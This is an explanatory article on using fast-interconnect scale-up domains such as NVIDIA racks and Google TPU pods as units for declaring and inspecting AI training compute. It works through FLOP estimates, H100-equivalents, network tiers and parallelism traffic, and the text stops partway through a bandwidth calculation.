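# Fast-interconnect domains as units for counting AI compute: NVLink racks, TPU pods and what can be combined into one training run

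## What is a scale-up domain, and why might an inspector count by it?

A scale-up domain is a group of AI chips connected by links that are many times faster per chip than the network outside the group. The domain in NVIDIA's current racks has 72 chips, and Google's largest domain has 9,600. The term comes from computer engineering, where it helps programmers decide how to divide a large job. It also matters for AI governance, because many proposed rules for the most powerful AI systems concern computing capacity ("compute"), and anyone who declares, inspects or limits compute has to choose what to count.

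Suppose a treaty obliges a state to declare its AI compute, and an inspector must record the training capacity of a hall with 100 racks of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72. The inspector could correctly write "100 racks", "7,200 chips" or "one hall". Which entry is useful depends on what the chips can do together, and therefore on the cables connecting them, which may run under the floor and out of the building.

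### How much training a hall can do

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Most are GPUs, which descend from graphics processors, but Google designs its own kind, called the TPU. In a training run, many chips work on one model for weeks or months. They pass data through the model, measure its errors and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. The chips usually exchange results at every round of adjustment because they are all adjusting the same model.

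Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, gives the rule of thumb that the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Two of the six operations run the data through the model, and the other four calculate how to correct the parameters.

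An inspector can reach a similar total from the hardware. The formula is chips × time × peak speed × utilization, where utilization is the share of peak speed that the run turns into useful training operations. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. According to NVIDIA, a Rubin chip peaks at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, 90 days in the hall therefore yield:

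7,200 chips × 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is enough, by the rule of thumb, to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hall would need about 500 days to match it.

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be very informative. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The computing capacity of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Analysts therefore convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100, a 2022 chip that performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. On this scale,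 a Rubin chip counts as 4 and the hall as about 29,000.

The conversion to H100-equivalents depends on the number format, because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers and the gain varies between designs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses 8-bit speed wherever a chip supports it. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, according to the system figures in *The Hot Chip is a Rack* (2025), a tutorial at the Hot Chips chip-design conference. A Rubin chip performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵. At 8-bit speed, a Rubin chip therefore counts as almost 9 H100s, and the same hall counts as 63,000. Two inspectors using different formats could count the chips correctly and still disagree by a factor of two, so a declaration in H100-equivalents also has to specify the number format.

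### Three tiers of network

A total in H100-equivalents counts chips regardless of location, but how much of that total one training run can use depends on the networks between the chips. These networks come in three tiers. The scale-up network, which is NVLink in NVIDIA's racks and ICI in Google's pods, connects chips within a domain. The scale-out network uses Ethernet or InfiniBand, two common data-center technologies, to join domains within a building or campus. The scale-across network uses long-distance fiber to join data centers so that they can work on one job. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), writing for Google in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, explain that this last tier is needed because training now demands more power and space than a single data center has.

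| Network | What it joins | Bandwidth per chip, one way | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Chips within a domain | 1,500 GB/s | Under 1 microsecond |
| Scale-out | Domains within a building or campus | About 200 GB/s | About 2 to 30 microseconds |
| Scale-across | Data centers | Roughly 25 to 67 GB/s | 50 microseconds and up |

The upper two bandwidths are one-way figures for a Rubin chip. They are about half the figures on NVIDIA's specification sheet, because vendors often add the two directions of a link together. The sheet lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 TB/s of networking bandwidth per chip, and a footnote marks the networking figure as bidirectional. Elsewhere, NVIDIA describes NVLink's bandwidth as bidirectional too, and gives an older, preliminary figure of 3.6 TB/s for Rubin. A chip can therefore send 1.5 TB/s inside the domain and about 0.2 TB/s outside it.

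A second source of error is that makers of network adapters usually quote speeds in bits, while NVLink's figures are in bytes. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that the adapter for Rubin runs at 1.6 terabits per second per chip, which is 0.2 terabytes per second. Comparing that with NVLink's 3 TB/s gives a fifteenfold gap at the edge of the domain, twice the real one.

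Specification sheets don't give a scale-across figure per chip, because the chips share the long-distance links. We can estimate one from the oversubscription ratio, which compares what the chips could send with what the shared links can carry. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) reports ratios from 3:1 to 8:1 between Meta's buildings within one region, and higher ratios between regions. Dividing 200 GB/s by 3 and by 8 gives the range in the table. This assumes that all chips send at once and that an operator of Rubin chips would build its links in the same proportions as Meta.

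A rough calculation supports this. Meta's links between a pair of regions carry 16 to 48 petabits per second, according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). If that is a one-way figure and 100,000 chips share the links, each chip gets 20 to 60 GB/s. Distance also adds a delay that more bandwidth can't remove. According to NVIDIA, a signal takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so 100 kilometers add half a millisecond each way.

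Google's chips also have less scale-out than scale-up bandwidth, and the gap is larger. For the TPU 8t, Google's current training chip, ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) lists 19.2 terabits per second of scale-up bandwidth and 400 gigabits per second of scale-out bandwidth. The ratio is 48 as printed, but 24 if the scale-up figure sums both directions and the scale-out figure does not.

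The edge of the domain is a sharper boundary in the network than the wall of the building. Bandwidth per chip falls more than sevenfold at the edge of a Rubin rack. The change at the wall can be slight, because Meta's network already narrows inside the building. Li and colleagues give ratios of 2:1 to 4:1 between zones inside a building and 3:1 or more between buildings. Whether a sharp drop in bandwidth stops a training run depends on how much data the run has to send across the boundary.

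The line between scale-out and scale-across is also unclear. Li and colleagues call any training across several buildings scale-across, but Google designed its scale-out network around what Siman-Tov and Singh call a "campus-as-a-computer" philosophy. Google reaches other sites through a separate network that also connects the chips to storage, so an inspector in a hall wired this way could not rule out training traffic on the storage cables.

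### Units of account and areas of account

An accounting unit is what a declaration lists and an inspector checks. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), verifiers must confirm that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centers. "Large-scale" here means thousands of chips working for several months, so an accounting unit for this purpose can miss a few stray chips but not a whole data center hall.

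Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s. Their basic tool is the material balance area, an area in or outside a facility where it is possible to determine the quantity of nuclear material in each transfer in or out and, when necessary, the physical inventory inside. The IAEA (2022), the agency that verifies states' commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, takes this definition from the 1972 model safeguards agreement. The operator keeps a running record of transfers and periodically takes a physical inventory. Any difference between the inventory expected from the records and the physical inventory is called "material unaccounted for", and inspectors check whether measurement error can explain it.

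The criteria for drawing these areas carry over to compute fairly well. The size of an area should be related to how accurately its balance can be calculated. Its borders should use containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, so that measurement can concentrate on a few key points. Inspectors may merge several areas into one where their needs allow it. A state may also ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process, and AI companies would surely want the same for their cluster designs. Small, scattered locations can be grouped into a catch-all area.

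Safeguards practice also separates the amount of material from its location, a distinction that discussions of compute tend to blur. The IAEA records plutonium in grams and natural uranium in kilograms, whichever area the material is in. A declaration of compute likewise needs a unit for the amount and a unit for the location. The H100-equivalent can serve as the first, but what should serve as the second is an open question.

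The analogy fails in one important way. Someone who wants to combine plutonium from two areas has to move it, and inspectors can measure it as it leaves. But chips in two halls can join a single training run without moving, if a cable connects the halls and someone changes the software settings. Inspectors who use balance areas for compute must therefore track data links as well as deliveries. For similar reasons, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifying "cluster configuration", meaning which chips and network parts are connected for a run. The paper argues that high-bandwidth communication between chips is a key requirement for training the most advanced systems.

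### The candidates

The smallest unit an inspector could count is the chip. A chip is well defined and has a serial number, but it is easy to carry off, and a list of chips doesn't show how they are connected.

The next unit is the scale-up domain, which people often loosely call "the rack". For NVIDIA's NVL72, the domain is one rack. Google's TPU 8t pod fills 300 racks, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so an inspector who counted racks there would be counting parts of a domain.

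Neither a data hall nor a campus corresponds to a fixed part of the network. Meta's Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster, will span several data center buildings when complete, and a single hall could contain two clusters with no link between them. Halls and campuses are easy to identify, though, because a hall has clear physical boundaries and satellite images can help locate a campus.

The last candidate is a network-defined cluster, meaning all the chips connected by links above a stated speed, wherever they are. This comes closest to what a regulator cares about, but the inspector has to know how the chips are wired together. The count also depends heavily on the chosen speed. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, write that Google can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one scale-out network and more than a million in one training cluster. The same chip thus belongs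 to a pod, a much larger network and a still larger cluster, and which of these is declared depends on the speed threshold.

### The case for the domain, and how to test it

The argument for counting by scale-up domain is that people already treat it as one object. Customers order it, technicians install it and programmers can use it as a single machine; NVIDIA advertises the 72 chips of a Vera Rubin rack as usable "as a single high-performance accelerator". According to Hot Chips, plain copper cable is the cheapest and most reliable medium, but it reaches only about a meter at current signal speeds. NVIDIA therefore packs its domain into one rack, built in the previous generation around a spine of more than 5,000 cables. An operator would not casually rewire that between two inspections. An inspector who recognizes the model also knows its nominal capacity, which for a Vera Rubin rack is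 about 290 H100-equivalents at 16 bits.

NVIDIA also describes the whole data center as one computer. *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* discusses the rack's cable spine and, shortly after, has the heading "The Data Center Is the Computer", because training a large model takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Describing either the rack or the data center as a single computer is marketing, but both descriptions are accurate. A rack is installed as one machine, and training a frontier model uses many racks together.

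Three tests can decide between the candidate units. The test closest to a treaty's purpose is whether the unit tracks combinable capacity, meaning the chips that can work on one training run without an unacceptable loss of speed or model quality. If the unit is too small, an operator can declare one enormous cluster as a long list of entries that each look harmless, and if it is too large, the declaration groups chips that could never usefully work on the same run.

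An inspector must also be able to see and count the unit, preferably without learning the owner's secrets. Racks mostly meet this requirement, but some may be only partly filled. NVIDIA lists support for running partially filled racks as a feature of its newest NVLink switch, so the 100 racks in the hall may hold fewer than 7,200 chips.

Finally, the unit should stay the same between inspections so that the inspector can compare counts. Copper-wired racks seem to meet this requirement. TPU pods are harder to count consistently because optical switches connect their racks and, as ServeTheHome reports, can divide the pod into slices of any size or shape. A pod that an inspector records as one domain in March could be running as forty in April, even if no rack has moved.

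## How large are these domains, and how much training can one do alone?

Excluding older eight-chip servers, the fastest domain on the market is about 500 times as fast as the slowest. One version of Amazon's Trainium3 UltraServer joins 64 chips and has the 16-bit speed of 43 H100s. A full pod of Ironwood, Google's seventh TPU generation, has the speed of about 21,500 H100s. The table lists the main products on sale or announced by late 2026, from slowest to fastest. Speeds are in petaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ operations per second.

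| Domain | Chips | Bandwidth per chip, one way | Peak 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Links | Floor space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer, Gen1 | 64 | About 1.1 TB/s | 43 | 43 | – | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer, Gen2 | 144 | About 1.1 TB/s | 97 | 98 | – | Several servers |
| NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | 180 | 182 | Copper | 1 rack |
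| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1.5 TB/s | 288 | 291 | Copper | 1 rack |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | About 0.4 TB/s | 300 | About 300 | Optical | 16 racks |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | 360 | 364 | Short links inside the rack | 1 wide rack |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | About 1 TB/s | About 4,000 (estimate) | About 4,000 | Optical between cabinets | 160 cabinets |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 0.6 TB/s | 21,300 | 21,500 | Optical between racks | 144 racks |
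| Google TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 1.2 TB/s | About 30,000 (estimate) | About 30,500 | Optical between racks | 300 racks |

### Reading the makers' figures

Most of these numbers come from the makers, but an inspector couldn't simply copy them, because NVIDIA doesn't list the same kind of speed for every rack. It lists a 16-bit speed of 360 petaFLOP/s for both the GB200 rack and the newer GB300 rack. That is a "sparse" speed, which a chip reaches only when half the numbers in one of its inputs are zeros in a regular pattern that it can skip. Large training runs normally use dense data. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips, gives a dense speed of 2.5 petaFLOP/s per GB200 chip, or 180 for the rack, and StorageReview, a hardware site, gives the same speed for the chip in the GB300. For the Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA lists the dense speed of 288 petaFLOP/s, so comparing its listed speeds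 would wrongly suggest that the new rack is slower than the one it replaces.

Estimating the TPU 8t's 16-bit speed takes more guesswork, because Google advertises only the 4-bit speed of 12.6 petaFLOP/s per chip. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the 4-bit format doubles the throughput of the chip's main arithmetic unit, so the 8-bit speed should be about 6.3 petaFLOP/s. If the 16-bit speed is half of that, as on Ironwood, each chip reaches about 3.15 petaFLOP/s and the pod about 30,000.

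At equal precision, Google's new pod would have about 1.4 times the compute performance of its predecessor, Ironwood. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives the ratio as nearly three, but that appears to compare 121,000 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits with Ironwood's 42,500 at 8 bits.

The bandwidths are one-way, so they are half the figures the makers publish. Google Cloud's documentation page *TPU7x (Ironwood)* labels Ironwood's 1,200 GB/s as bidirectional. The 19.2 terabits per second that ITPro reports for the TPU 8t is exactly twice that, so it very likely covers both directions too. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists 2,048 GiB/s per chip for Trainium3, and halving that assumes it also covers both directions. The Huawei rows use figures the company published in 2025. It gave the Atlas 950's speed as 8,000 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, and the 16-bit estimate is half of that.

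Customers may not have some of these machines yet. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* listed Ironwood as available to anyone and the TPU 8t as still "coming soon". Reports about Helios conflict. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) puts the start of production in July, while The Next Web puts mass production in the second quarter of 2027.

### Why one domain fits in a rack and another fills a hall

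In NVIDIA's racks, all traffic between chips goes through switches. According to NVIDIA, each chip in the GB200 rack has 18 NVLink ports and each of the nine switch trays has 144, so the 72 chips use every switch port (72 × 18 = 9 × 144). Any chip can reach any other through a single switch. Adding a 73rd chip would require more switch ports, probably a second layer of switches, and longer cables.

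Cable length limits the size of a domain more than NVLink itself does. Copper reaches only about a meter at these speeds, while the NVLink generation in the GB200 supports up to 576 chips in one domain. The number 72 therefore reflects how many chips NVIDIA can cool and wire within copper's reach. A domain also doesn't have to match a single rack. NVIDIA describes a GB200 version with 36 chips in one rack, and another that spreads 72 chips over two racks.

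AMD's domains have also grown, from 8 chips to 72. Its previous chip, the MI355X, had seven scale-up links, one to each of the other seven chips in its server. The new MI455X has 36 links, which run to switches. AMD says the circuits for these links can be much more compact than those of an ordinary network adapter because they only carry traffic between chips over short distances.

AMD also says that customers can get the older MI355X in full racks, but that such a rack is usually a cluster of eight-chip servers on a scale-out network. An inspector looking at two AMD racks might therefore see a single domain in one and several smaller domains in the other.

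Amazon's Trainium3 uses two layers of switches to join 144 chips in what AWS calls "a single scale-up domain". Chips within a server share a first-level switch, and second-level switches connect the servers.

Google's large pods instead connect chips in a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose rows wrap around so that the last chip in each row connects to the first. Each chip links directly to six neighbors, two along each axis, and data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. The grid can grow without bigger switches because every chip needs six links whether the pod has 500 chips or 9,000.

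The drawback of a torus is that data may need many hops to reach its destination. The farthest chip is half a ring away along each axis, so Gupta and Mugazambi calculate a maximum of 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops for a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips. If an operator arranged Ironwood's 9,216 chips as 16 × 24 × 24, the maximum would be 32. Bandwidth is also less flexible in a torus. An Ironwood chip can send 0.6 TB/s in total but only 0.1 TB/s over each of its six links, whereas a Rubin chip can direct its whole 1.5 TB/s at any one of the other 71 chips in the rack. The bandwidth column in the table does not show this difference, which matters for models that need every chip to exchange data with every other.

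For that reason, Google dropped the torus in the TPU 8i, the 8t's sister chip, designed for running models and for the later stages of training. The 8i has four chips to a board and eight boards to a group, with copper cables inside the group. Optical links connect up to 36 groups, and no chip is more than seven hops from another. The domain is much smaller as a result, and its size is ambiguous. Thirty-six groups of 32 chips make 1,152, but Gupta and Mugazambi give a maximum of 1,024 active chips. The declaration form would have to specify whether spares count.

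Optical links let a domain extend beyond one rack. Google's optical switches redirect light from one fiber to another, so racks at opposite ends of a hall can be adjacent in the grid. An Ironwood rack holds 64 chips, according to the hardware site Wccftech, so a full pod takes 144 racks. Google puts the pod's power at nearly 10 megawatts, according to XPU.pub, which analyzes AI chips. A TPU 8t pod has only 4% more chips but takes 300 racks, according to ServeTheHome, with 32 chips in each. An inspector who measured Google's capacity by counting racks would see it double between the two generations for almost the same number of chips.

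Google has been extending its scale-up network across racks since 2017 (Patel, Xie and Nishball, *TPUv7*, 2025). It announced Ironwood in sizes of 256 and 9,216 chips (insideHPC, *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU*, 2025). The smaller version is about 600 H100-equivalents, one thirty-sixth of the larger, so the size of the domain can't be inferred from the product name alone.

NVIDIA planned to build larger domains with Kyber, a denser rack for its next chip, Rubin Ultra. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reports, citing SemiAnalysis, that Kyber was delayed by problems with the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the parts of the rack. NVIDIA has also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected, which leaves it without a proven way to scale Rubin Ultra beyond its current type of rack.

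AMD has announced a larger domain for its next generation, the MI500, with both copper and optical links, according to Futurum's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*. A rule written today around 72-chip racks would probably need revising within a few years, though the Kyber delay pushes that back somewhat.

### Dies, packages and devices

So far "chip" has meant a package, the finished component that a technician installs. A package can contain several dies, the individual pieces of silicon. A Rubin package has two large dies, each about as big as current manufacturing allows, along with stacks of memory.

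NVIDIA has changed whether it counts dies or packages as GPUs. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on data-center hardware, quotes an earlier report that NVIDIA was promising the "Vera Rubin NVL144" for the second half of 2026. The 144 was the number of dies. NVIDIA now sells the same rack, with the same silicon, as the NVL72, after its number of packages.

Both labels are defensible, but a declaration has to use one of them. The hall with 100 racks from the earlier example holds 7,200 GPUs by the current name and 14,400 by the old one. If a treaty required states to report any site with more than 10,000 GPUs, whether the hall had to be reported would depend on which name NVIDIA used. The change from "NVL72" to "NVL144" also made progress look faster than it was, because it suggested that the domain had doubled. NVIDIA's previous chip, Blackwell, also has two dies per package, but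 the company always counted it by the package.

The larger numbers on NVIDIA's roadmap have the same problem. The limit of 576 for the GB200's version of NVLink counts packages. The bandwidth confirms this, since 576 × 1.8 TB/s is just over the 1 petabyte per second that NVIDIA gives for such a domain. But when NVIDIA first presented Kyber, it called the system "NVL576", counting dies, with four to a package. Counted by packages, Kyber would be an NVL144, which used to be the name of the Vera Rubin rack.

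Even the word "chip" is ambiguous. NVIDIA's specification sheet for the Vera Rubin NVL72 lists a total of 1,296 NVIDIA and memory chips, and each Rubin GPU accounts for 12 of them.

Counting the devices that software reports would not help much. According to Google Cloud, each Ironwood package contains two chiplets, which programming tools list as separate devices. A query to a full pod would therefore return 18,432 devices, whereas the previous large training TPU, the v5p, appeared as one device per chip. AMD's MI455X can start up as one, two, four or eight partitions so that several customers can share it. A Helios rack of 72 packages could therefore appear as 72 units or as many as 576, depending on how it is configured.

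A rack's total operations per second do not depend on whether one counts packages or dies. The Vera Rubin rack performs 288 petaFLOP/s, whether counted as 72 packages at 4 petaFLOP/s each or 144 dies at 2 petaFLOP/s each. An inspector who counts packages and multiplies by the chip model's dense speed will get the same total under any naming scheme, provided that the speed is also per package.

### A 90-day run inside one domain

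The formula from the previous section gives the amount of training that each domain could do alone. For a GB200 NVL72 at 40% utilization over 90 days, the result is:

180 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP

A pod of Google's 2023 TPU v5p has 8,960 chips, each performing 459 × 10¹² operations per second, for a total of 4,113 petaFLOP/s. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* gives the same total. The same calculation as before yields 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the pod, more than twenty times as much as for the newer NVIDIA rack.

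For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier models covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Domain | Training in 90 days (FLOP) | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 UltraServer, 144 chips | 3.0 × 10²³ | 8.2 years | 82 years |
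| GB200 NVL72 | 5.6 × 10²³ | 4.4 years | 44 years |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 9.0 × 10²³ | 2.8 years | 28 years |
| AMD Helios | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years | 22 years |
| TPU v5p pod | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 70 days | 1.9 years |
| Ironwood pod | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 14 days | 136 days |
| TPU 8t pod (estimate) | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | 10 days | 96 days |

A single rack could not reach either threshold in any realistic time. By the rule of thumb for training, a Vera Rubin rack could train a respectable small model, with 20 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion tokens, in 90 days. Speed limits the rack more than memory does. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter itself, its latest correction and the running averages that the training method keeps. A model with 500 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 terabytes, plus working space. The rack has 20.7 terabytes, so it could hold that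 model, but training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 25 years.

An Ironwood pod, by contrast, passes the European threshold in two weeks and would pass the Californian one in four and a half months, without sending any data to another domain. By the rough estimate above, Huawei's Atlas 950 would perform slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, close to the total for the TPU v5p.

Results this close to a threshold depend on the assumptions. Patel and colleagues give 30% as a rule of thumb for the utilization of NVIDIA's chips in training. At that rate, the TPU v5p pod would perform 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, just below the European threshold. At 50%, the TPU 8t pod would reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the Californian threshold. The number format has a larger effect. Ironwood is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so if a developer could do the whole run at 8 bits with 40% utilization,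 one pod would perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

Peak petaFLOP/s figures may also not be comparable across companies. Patel and colleagues report that even in tests designed to push chips to their maximum, H100-generation chips reached about 80% of their advertised peak, Blackwell chips somewhere in the 70s, and AMD's MI300 series only 50 to 70%. They attribute the shortfall to power delivery, which keeps the chips from sustaining the clock speeds behind the advertised numbers.

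Google designed its TPUs mainly for its own use and had less reason to inflate their specifications, so Patel and colleagues expect TPUs to achieve a larger share of their peak performance in training than Blackwell does. If they are right, H100-equivalents calculated from specification sheets understate the pods' compute relative to that of the GPU racks. But the error would be tens of percent, while an Ironwood pod has about 59 times the compute of the fastest rack, AMD's Helios.

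### What a count of domains would miss

With a gap that wide, the number of domains is not a usable measure of capacity. Suppose a treaty required states to declare every site with more than ten scale-up domains. It would cover a site with eleven Vera Rubin racks, worth 3,200 H100-equivalents, but not a site with nine Ironwood pods, worth 193,000. It takes 74 Vera Rubin racks to match one of Google's Ironwood pods, so a register of domains would have 74 entries for the racks and one for the pod.

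A regulator could fix this by converting each domain to H100-equivalents. Each entry would need to list the chip model, the number of packages installed and the dense speed at a stated number format. But a list of chips would give the same total, so grouping them by domain would not help measure the amount of compute. It could still help measure how much compute can be combined, if a training run could not extend beyond one domain.

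The sizes in the table suggest that a single domain is too small for the largest training runs. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take an Ironwood pod 680 days, a TPU 8t pod about 480 days, and a Vera Rubin rack well over a century. Developers finish such runs in months, so they must be using many domains at once, or in Google's case at least several. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's own racks is rarely large enough for AI at full scale, and that companies training frontier models distribute the work across racks and data centers.

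## What does training send across the edge of a domain?

Domains that share a training run mainly exchange gradients, which are corrections to the model's parameters, once per training step. This is so little data relative to the computation needed to produce it that an ordinary scale-out network can join thousands of racks in one run. The fast links inside a domain connect chips that hold parts of the same copy of the model and have to exchange data in every layer.

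### One training step

Llama 3.1 405B is a good example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) documents its training in unusual detail. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 H100s, in servers whose eight GPUs form one domain. Each step used a batch of about 16 million tokens, in sequences of 8,192. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a step requires 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the reported 400 × 10¹² FLOP per second per GPU, the step lasts about 6.2 seconds.

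During a step, the tokens pass through the model's 126 layers. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers, called its activations. This forward pass ends with a prediction of each next token. A backward pass then carries the errors through the layers in reverse and calculates a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and size of its correction.

At 16 bytes per parameter, the model takes up 6.5 terabytes during training, but an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes, so engineers have to split the model across GPUs as well as the batch.

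Tensor parallelism splits the matrices of each layer over several chips. Each chip multiplies the activations by its own slice of the matrix and gets a partial result, so the chips have to add up their results before the calculation can continue. They do this with an all-reduce, in which every chip contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum. For Llama, Meta split each layer over the eight GPUs of one server. This traffic comes to about 118 GB per GPU per step by the formula in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). The formula treats the two halves of a layer as one block, so the true figure is probably about twice as high. NVLink on an H100 moves 118 GB in a quarter of a second. The server's network adapters, at 50 GB/s per GPU, would need 2.4 seconds, and the chips would spend much of that time waiting.

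Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now prefer. In these models, part of each layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for any one token, according to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Because the experts sit on different chips, each token's activations must travel to its experts and back. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of Kimi K2.7 Code, in which a token has 7,168 activations and goes to eight experts. At two bytes per activation, one trip moves 8 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or about 115 KB. With the return trip, and both trips again in the backward pass, each token causes about 460 KB of traffic in every such layer.

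Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of chips, called stages. Only the activations at the border between two stages have to move, 32 KB per token in each direction for Llama. The drawback is that the last stage idles until the first tokens reach it. If the software cuts the batch into *m* pieces and sends them through *p* stages one after another, the chips idle for a share (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time. Meta used 16 stages and had 16 sequences per copy of the model, which would mean idling 48% of the time if each sequence were one piece. Engineers reduce this by giving each stage several separate blocks of layers, so that work reaches every stage sooner, but the tokens then cross the borders more often.

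Data parallelism copies the whole model and gives each copy a different part of the batch. Meta split each copy of Llama across 128 GPUs, using eight-way tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline stages, and ran 128 copies. At the end of each step, the copies average their gradients so that they all make the same update.

| Form of parallelism | What the chips exchange | How often | Llama 3.1 405B, per GPU and step | Usual network |
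|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results | In every layer | At least 118 GB | Scale-up |
| Expert | Activations sent to experts and back | In every layer with experts | None, as it has no experts | Scale-up, if the domain is large enough |
| Pipeline | Activations between stages | At every border between stages | 1 GB or more | Scale-out |
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 6 GB | Scale-out |

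Of the amounts in the table, activations double when the batch has twice as many tokens, but the number of gradients depends only on the number of parameters. A larger batch therefore allows more computation for each exchange of gradients. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, observed this effect on a single server with eight B300 GPUs. Utilization rose from 25% to 41% when they raised the batch from 131,000 tokens to 4.2 million. Each figure comes from one run of a small model, but the increase is in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

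Delay also matters less for gradient traffic, because chips can send one layer's gradients while they calculate the next layer's, whereas tensor parallelism holds up the next operation. Delay inside a domain is short and the same between any two GPUs, as *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) explains, while delay outside it depends on the route and on competing traffic. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside the server and used data parallelism across the whole cluster. NVIDIA similarly advises keeping tensor and expert parallelism within the NVLink domain and using pipeline stages to scale beyond it.

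Engineers can still choose which traffic crosses the edge. Nebius' *Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* describes how NVIDIA's software places a 340-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs in two racks. The four copies of each pipeline stage share a rack, so they average their gradients over NVLink, and only activations travel between the racks. An inspector who measured traffic between two racks could see activations, gradients or both, depending on a software setting.

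### The condition for adding another domain

Suppose that every domain holds one complete copy of a model with *N* parameters and processes *T* tokens per step. Its peak speed is *F* operations per second, of which it uses a share *u*. The computation then takes 6*NT*/(*Fu*) seconds. If the domain has to send *b* bytes per gradient and can send *W* bytes per second to the outside, the exchange takes *bN*/*W* seconds. It fits within the computation if

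*bN*/*W* ≤ 6*NT*/(*Fu*), or *T* ≥ *bFu*/(6*W*)

The bandwidth needed to send gradients does not depend on the size of the model. A model with ten times as many parameters has ten times as many gradients to send, but each token also takes ten times as much computation, so there is ten times as long to send them.

The value of *b* depends on how the domains perform the all-reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each participant must receive about two numbers for every number in the sum, roughly one while the sum builds up and one when the result comes back. Network switches that do the adding can cut this to about one. The calculations below assume such switches and 16-bit gradients, so *b* is 2 bytes each way. Without such switches, the required number of tokens would double.

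Take a GB200 NVL72 rack with a network adapter of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU. The 72 adapters together send 3.6 TB/s, and the rack's peak speed is 180 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A utilization of 35% is close to the 34% that NVIDIA measured for DeepSeek-V3 on these chips in 16-bit training. The condition becomes:

*T* ≥ 2 × 180 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 / (6 × 3.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 5,800 tokens

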